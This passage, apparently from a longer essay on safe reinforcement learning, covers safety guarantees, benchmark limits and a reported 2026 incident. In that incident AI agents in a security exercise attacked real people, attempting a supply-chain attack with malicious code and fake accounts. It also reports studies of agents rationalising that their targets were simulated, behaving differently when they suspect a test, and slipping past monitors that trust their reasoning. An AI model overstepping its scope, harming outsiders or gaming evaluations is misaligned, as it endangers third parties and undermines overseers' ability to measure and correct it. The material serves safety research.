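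Suppose δ is 0.025, the drone starts at the commanded tilt, α and β are both 0.5, and L is 0.02 per degree. If the commands change by 10 degrees in total, the last term is 0.2 and the guarantee is 77.5%. If they change by 50 degrees, the last term is 1 and there is no guarantee. A long flight with many turns therefore needs a very accurate controller.

The theorem assumes that the simplified simulator is exact whenever the drone has the commanded tilt, and that both systems start from the same distribution of positions and velocities. It therefore covers the delay in tilting but not a gust of wind or an obstacle that the simulator lacks. L must also be finite, which Rabiei and colleagues call a mild assumption because random noise makes the outcomes of similar tilts overlap. However, their equations for the test drone contain no noise, so even a tiny error in tilt always leads to a different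 next state. No finite L covers that case, so the theorem does not strictly apply to their experiment.

Rabiei and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian to train a simulated drone to fly to a goal on the edge of its safe region. They then tried controllers of varying speed and damping, with 100 starting conditions for each. Failures occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, where tracking errors were also highest. This supports the predicted link between tracking and safety. But 100 random starts without a failure leave an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, which does not establish the target of 2.5%. Establishing that target would take 119 starts without a failure.

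The training constraint was also looser than the one in the theorem. It limited the average discounted cost per step to 0.025, whereas the theorem limits the total per episode. In an episode of 200 steps, an average of 0.025 allows about five unsafe steps.

### What benchmark scores measure

Most published comparisons of safe reinforcement learning algorithms come from shared benchmarks, and Safety-Gymnasium is among the most widely used. Ji and colleagues describe no separate test layouts in the main text of their Safety-Gymnasium paper. In the Goal task, the program moves the goal to a new random place each time the robot reaches it but keeps the rest of the layout. Safety Gym, the suite that Safety-Gymnasium extends, draws a new layout for every episode. The evaluation layouts still come from the same generator as the training layouts, with the same robot, dynamics and kinds of hazard.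 A high score therefore shows that the policy has not simply memorised one map, but it measures safety only within the training distribution.

Many algorithms exceed the cost limit even there. Ji and colleagues report results for eight constrained algorithms on 20 navigation tasks, and the average cost was above the limit in 87 of the 160 combinations. Results also vary greatly between implementations of the same algorithm. On PointGoal1, the cost of constrained policy optimisation was 1.10 times the limit in their own implementation and 1.99 and 2.05 times in two others. Those figures come from ten evaluation runs over three training seeds, so a small difference between two algorithms may be due to chance. Ji and colleagues also warn that results from their simulated tasks may not transfer to complex real applications.

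A safety probability is more informative than an average cost, because an average below 25, the usual limit in these comparisons, can hide rare catastrophes. Wagner and colleagues reported a safety probability for each method on the harder level 2 tasks of the same suite, with a cost limit of zero, but the environments were no less familiar.

The diabetes benchmark separates its environments by patient. Developers could build a similar split into a navigation suite by reserving some layouts, hazard types and physical parameters for testing. CRAX's main comparison reports the final policy's average cost over 128 episodes of the task it trained on. Researchers could test extrapolation by training on the lowest of CRAX's three difficulty levels and testing on the highest, which in the Goal task has more hazards of more kinds. CRAX also trains policies up to 200 times as fast as comparable suites,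 and Tomilin and colleagues use that speed to run more seeds and tune more widely. The same speed would make it practical to test a policy in 3,000 held-out layouts.

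## Language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

A simulator can generate thousands of new layouts for a robot and record every collision. Generating new environments and recording violations are both harder when the agent is a language model, a network trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. Such an agent acts by writing text to answer a user, edit files in a code repository or send commands to tools such as a web browser. Its environment is the conversation, repository or computer system in which it works, and its constraints are often written rules, such as an instruction to leave systems outside an exercise alone.

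*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats language-model safety as a constrained Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action is a choice of words, and each of several discounted costs has to stay within a limit. The mathematics is the same as for a robot, but the costs are much harder to write down because whether a sentence or command is harmful depends on its context. The paper therefore learns the costs from data, treating each as a weighted sum of features, as in Lindner and colleagues' driving experiments.

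### Written rules and graders

Developers can also use a grader, often another language model, to judge whether the agent's actions broke the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tested this in a grid with hazards and in a simulated robot task, with 20 written constraints for each. It trained agents with PPO-Lagrangian, using costs that language models predicted from the text of the constraint instead of the true costs. The agents learned safer behaviour, but the predictor sometimes wrongly classified risky, permitted actions as violations, which made the agents more cautious than the rule required.

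Missed violations are worse than false alarms. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of episodes and the grader catches half of these, the measured rate is 5%, so the agent appears to meet a 5% limit while breaking the rule twice as often. Training can also make the grader less accurate over time, because violations it misses earn reward without being penalised. A robot's contact sensor works the same way in every building, but a grader has to generalise to new environments, as the agent does.

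### An exercise with no permitted solution

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that agents in one of its security tests had attacked real people. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm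 resulted.

The test conditions were unusually permissive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards which normally block cyberattacks were off.

A configuration error had also left the exercise without an apparent solution. In CMDP terms, no feasible policy could obtain the flag, and the best safe behaviour was to stop and report failure. The agent's list of out-of-scope systems did not include the maintainer, because nobody had expected an agent to look for one. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying that it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people. The exercise therefore tested whether a general limit from training would hold in a case that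 no written rule covered.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown little sign of the problem. Mythos 5 did about as well in them as an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic rated it ahead of nearly all its other previous models, but noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal.

### Telling the agent that its target is real

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". If it attacked because it falsely believed they were simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

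Long tasks overflow a model's working context, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary that the model writes. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added between 0 and 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. Starting from each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. A simulator without internet access produced all the tool results, so no action reached anyone.

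With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 statements it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If the true rate of continuing were below 89%, the probability of this result would be less than 5%.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, but the explicit ban had far more effect than evidence that the target was a real person. The experiment does not measure how often the model would disobey an ordinary instruction, because scope instructions normally appear in the user's request or the developer's standing instructions, which may carry more weight than a line in a summary.

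All of these runs start from a single situation, in which the model had already planned an attack and was about to carry it out. They provide a great deal of evidence about what happens in that situation, but little about how often a model would get into it. The category of continued attack was also broad and included preparing a harmful action as well as attempting or completing one.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

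Like Mythos 5, other models acted in ways that disagreed with their answers. In Järviniemi and colleagues' main comparison, six of the seven models frequently continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the disagreement depends on what the models are asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear disagreement in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

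A simpler version of this problem occurs in control tasks. In Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralisation, one agent's value function and policy responded differently to the end wall. Two outputs that agree in training can differ in a new environment. For a language model, these outputs are its answer to a question and its next step in a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to steps in a long task than to answers. Asking a model whether an action is wrong therefore does not measure whether the model will avoid it.

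The researchers also examined the models' reasons for regarding the maintainer as simulated. They identified 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared in the models' answers. For example, 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited as evidence a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

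One of these arguments, which appeared in 17% of the answers, was that a responsible exercise would never authorise an attack on an uninvolved person, so the person in question must be part of the exercise. The model started from the correct safety rule but used it to revise its view of the facts instead of its plan. An agent that infers friction from its recent movements cannot adjust its estimate to fit its plan in this way, because it computes the estimate from those movements with a fixed calculation. A language model produces the estimate and the plan in the same stream of text, so the plan can influence the estimate.

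Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 about four earlier incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during other security exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed the individual tool results from that run to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Several times during the original run, the model had noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

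This evidence suggests that the stated belief resulted at least partly from the attack. It is not conclusive, because most of it is text written by the model under investigation, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determines its behaviour. In Anthropic's replay, Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous, but in the institute's replay it continued despite 16 statements that it was. The replays concerned different incidents, and the institute's began when the attack was already under way.

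Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its failure is closer to that of the agent that avoids red lava but walks into purple lava, since both misread which features make an action unsafe. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic reran parts of the recorded run, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

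### A hundred other exercises

To test whether the incident was specific to one exercise, Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated pipeline to write 100 scenarios. Each set a security challenge with a specified target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. An auditing program called Petri, running on Claude Opus 5, simulated the environment and its tools. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

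| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
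| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

(The GPT models come from OpenAI.)

Two models can look equally safe in one set of environments but very different in another. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had performed about equally in Anthropic's tests before release, but here their rates were 60% and 8%. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because 153 of the 200 runs with Opus 4.8 ended early when the model reached its text limit. But even if all 16 of its attempts came from the other 47 runs, its rate in those would be 34%, still below Mythos 5's 60%.

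GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero in the table, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, which reflects limited competence. A more capable model with the same inclinations might carry on, and the rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack to be out of scope or harmful. However, its 300 clean runs cover only 100 scenarios, so the 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios in which it would always attack is about 3%, not the 1% that 300 separate scenarios would give.

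A model's low rate of harmful actions in one set of scenarios is a poor guide to its rate in others. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% or less of runs in the institute's hundred scenarios, but took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time in Anthropic's replica of a misconfigured exercise, which could be solved only by going out of scope. The older Mythos 5 took such an action in the replica about 80% of the time. The two tests counted different actions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

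### When the agent suspects a test

Held-out environments are informative only if the agent behaves in them as it would in use. A wheeled robot has no concept of an evaluation, but a language model can recognise one and change its behaviour. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects that someone is testing its safety, v₁ its violation rate in those runs and v₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

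a·v₁ + (1 − a)·v₀.

If a model suspects a test 90% of the time during testing and never breaks the rule when it is suspicious, a measured violation rate of 1% means that it breaks the rule 10% of the time when it is not suspicious (v₀ = 10%). In ordinary use, where suspicion should be rarer, the violation rate would be close to 10%. Adding more test environments of the same kind would only make the 1% estimate more precise.

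This makes it harder to interpret the most encouraging result in the table, the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost zero for later Claude models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs and, when asked afterwards, at least partly identified the test's purpose in 45%. The newer models showed much more awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. The same doubt applies to Opus 5.5's clean record in the replay of the incident.

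Counting the suspicions a model writes in its reasoning probably underestimates a. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 states that the model is not always explicit about its awareness of being tested. For the earlier Mythos Preview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, and more often in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system. In different environments, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but could not rule out that this was because the models were aware of the evaluation.

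A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack more freely because it expects no real victims. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. It was right, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) still treats the result as a warning. This is reasonable because the attacks were outside the scope of the task even within the simulation, and because models also mistake real environments for simulations, as Mythos 5 did in the incident. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs of such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

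### Wider training and independent checks

Training language models on a greater variety of situations that call for restraint is roughly equivalent to domain randomisation. Anthropic found that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning in a held-out evaluation. This is the most direct evidence here that a limit learned in some text environments carries over to others, although it concerns the model's reasoning rather than whether it takes harmful actions.

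The source of the bias is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training process. Anthropic did, and found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs. These did not become more frequent as training went on, which is evidence against a direct incentive for biased reasoning. An incentive could still have been present in an earlier stage or arisen indirectly from training on other tasks. Anthropic identified no single root cause.

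Language-model agents can also have shields, usually classifiers or other models that monitor the agent's actions. Anthropic tested several of its own on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in its released Fable 5 model would have stopped all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. A monitor that reviewed the agent's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk.

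The shields for robots and insulin doses do not have this weakness, because they rely on a forecast of the next state, which a policy cannot change by argument. The result suggests that a checker for a language-model agent should see the proposed action and the evidence about its target, but not the agent's account of them. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 that judged each tool result separately were close to such a checker, and they interpreted the evidence more accurately than the copy carrying out the attack. But a checker that sees only one step at a time has the same limitation as the blocker in the lava grids. Opening an account or proposing a change to someone's code is harmless in most tasks, so the checker needs the longer record to recognise when such a step is part of an attack.
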